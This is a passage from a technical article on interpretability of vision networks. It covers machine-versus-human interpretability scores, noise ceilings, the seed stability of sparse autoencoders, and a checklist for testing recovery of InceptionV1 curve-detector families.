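For example, suppose the correct image has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets, and the wrong one has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40. The differences are 0.30 and −0.05, so the term in square brackets is 0.35. If $\alpha$ were 10, the predicted probability would be 97%. $\alpha$ controls how confident the predictions are, and Zimmermann and colleagues chose it using 5% of the human data. Because it is the method's only adjustable number, there is little room for overfitting.

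For individual units, the machine score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human score, compared with 0.70 for DISTS and about 0.5 for LPIPS, two older measures. For the averages of whole models, all three had correlations of about 0.98. A measure can evidently rank models almost perfectly while giving inaccurate scores to many of their units, so anyone using one on particular detectors should check it on individual units.

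Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions made in advance, using units in InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 that had no human scores. They selected the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 people do the tasks. People found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder, and the machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.85. This is strong evidence for the method, but choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation, so it would probably be lower for typical units.

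### What the machine score leaves out

A high score means that people can tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. The images come from the extreme ends of the activation range, with 200 at each end for 20 tasks. Like the top dataset examples, the score therefore can't distinguish a clock detector from a curve detector, and it gives little information about moderate activations.

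For convolutional layers, the method averages each activation map over all positions. This suits a unit that responds to a texture across the whole image. But a curve detector fires only along a short arc, so averaging may favour images with many small curves over images with one clear curve.

The score measures each unit separately, so it can't show whether two units belong to the same family. DreamSim could replace the workers in the intruder test, but the correlation of 0.80 may not hold for that task. Nobody has checked whether DreamSim groups curves at different angles as people do.

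InceptionV1 is also an unusually easy case. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models in 2024, and InceptionV1 had the highest average score, 0.91. Most models averaged between 0.80 and 0.91, and more accurate models tended to score lower. Good results on InceptionV1 may therefore overstate how well the same method would work on other models.

The high starting point also leaves little room for improvement. The 2024 study found that sparse autoencoders did about as well as the original neurons in one branch of mixed4b. In a ResNet-50 layer whose neurons were less interpretable, an autoencoder raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. The 2025 search for curve detectors in vision transformers found a clearer advantage, with human raters preferring learned directions to neurons in every layer.

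Zimmermann and colleagues warn that researchers might optimise networks for the score itself. A network could then score very well without becoming easier to understand. The same danger applies to clustering programs tuned with a machine score instead of human judges.

### Why perfect agreement is out of reach

The human scores contain noise of their own. Each one averages about 30 answers. If 85% of all people would get a unit right, the average of 30 answers has a standard error of

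$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{30}}\approx 0.065 .$$

Suppose that the true scores of different units have a standard deviation of 0.10. Even a program that knew every true score would then have a correlation with the measured ones of only

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.10^2+0.065^2}}\approx 0.84 .$$

Zimmermann and colleagues simulated such noise for their data and estimated that the highest measurable score is 0.82. Their score of 0.80 is close to that limit, so proving that a new method is better would require more human answers.

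Agreement on groups of neurons has a ceiling too. Even for the hand-picked groups in the NeuroCartography study, workers accepted some intruders, and the labels they wrote had an average similarity of 0.59. A single team made the catalogue, and its ceiling is still unknown. A second team could estimate it by sorting a sample of mixed3b neurons without seeing the catalogue's families, then calculating the adjusted Rand index between the two sortings.

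### Sparse autoencoders can disagree with themselves

The automatic side also varies. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and training it again from a different starting point can produce different directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this in several vision models by changing only the random seed. They match each direction $d_i$ from one run with a direction $d'_{\pi(i)}$ from another, choose the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that gives the best total, and average the cosines:

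$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)} .$$

The table shows results for DINOv2, a vision transformer, using 2,000 directions. The last column gives the share of the variance in the layer's activity that each method can reconstruct.

| Method | Stability | Variance rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a penalty on activity | 0.71 | 84% |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 90% |
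| JumpReLU autoencoder (learned thresholds) | 0.54 | 90% |
| Convex non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as meaning that half the concepts return in a second run and the other half are new. But the score is an average, so it would be the same if every direction returned moderately altered, with a cosine of 0.54. Counting the matches above a cosine threshold would distinguish the two cases.

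Studies of language models have found very different rates of matching features between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B were shared between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. The studies used different models, dictionary sizes and training methods, so these percentages don't give a general rate for vision networks.

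Unstable features, which don't reappear from one run to the next, seem to matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed them, the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's predictions worsened much less than when they removed stable features, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones. Although the individual unstable features changed across runs, together they covered much the same subspace, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same region of activity in different ways.

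For curve detectors, the agreement score could easily depend on the matching threshold. Suppose one run places ten curve directions 36 degrees apart, and a second run places its ten halfway between them. If the directions behave like points on the loop that curves trace in InceptionV1, the Fourier shares measured in 2026 imply a cosine of roughly 0.7 between neighbours 18 degrees apart. The second run would then recover all ten of the first run's directions at a threshold of 0.6, but none at 0.8. Comparing subspaces or tuning curves would show that both runs cover the full circle equally well.

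### Stability is not accuracy

The archetypal autoencoder in the table is stable because each of its directions has to be a weighted average of typical activation vectors from real images, plus a small correction. An ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere, including where no image produces any activity.

Part of the stability may come from where the directions start. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, every direction begins at one of the typical vectors, so runs that use the same vectors begin with the same directions, whatever the seed. The gain in stability would be more convincing if each run also chose its own typical vectors.

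A program that always returned the same arbitrary list of directions would score a perfect 1 for stability, so Fel and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They made collages of four objects from a fixed set, such as different gems, and trained each method with as many directions as there were objects in the set. For each object, they then found the direction that best indicated whether it was in the picture. Archetypal autoencoders averaged 94% to 96% accuracy, and ordinary ones 80% to 83%.

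Those 80% figures are no better than a direction that never fires would score. Each picture contains four of 20 possible objects, so any given object is absent from 80% of pictures. With nine objects, the smallest set in the test, a direction that never fires is right 56% of the time. The archetypal versions scored much higher than both baselines, but the ordinary autoencoders may have recovered less than their accuracy suggests. Precision and recall for each object would have shown whether they did.

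### A checklist for testing recovery

A convincing test on InceptionV1 would need little that doesn't already exist. The following list assumes that the reference is the catalogue's JSON files.

1. Write down the reference before running the program. State which families count, what happens to neurons without a clear category, and how close a direction has to be to count as a match.
2. Hold some families out. Park and colleagues chose their clustering settings partly by looking at the coherence of the results. One could instead tune a program on the families of conv2d2 and mixed3a, then score it once on those of mixed3b.
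3. Calculate chance baselines that are hard to beat. Shuffle the neurons among groups of the same sizes, both across the whole layer and within each branch, and run the program on an untrained copy of the network as well.
4. Keep the judges blind. Mix automatic, hand-made and random groups, take intruders from the same layer, and don't let anyone who knows the catalogue decide whether a doubtful match counts.
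5. Report every miss. For the curve family, this means listing which of the ten neurons the program failed to group and where it put them. The extra neurons or directions need a list too, along with their responses to drawn curves, because some may be detectors that people overlooked.
6. Repeat both sides. Train or run the program from several seeds, have a second person sort a sample of the neurons, and publish the two levels of agreement next to the recovery score.
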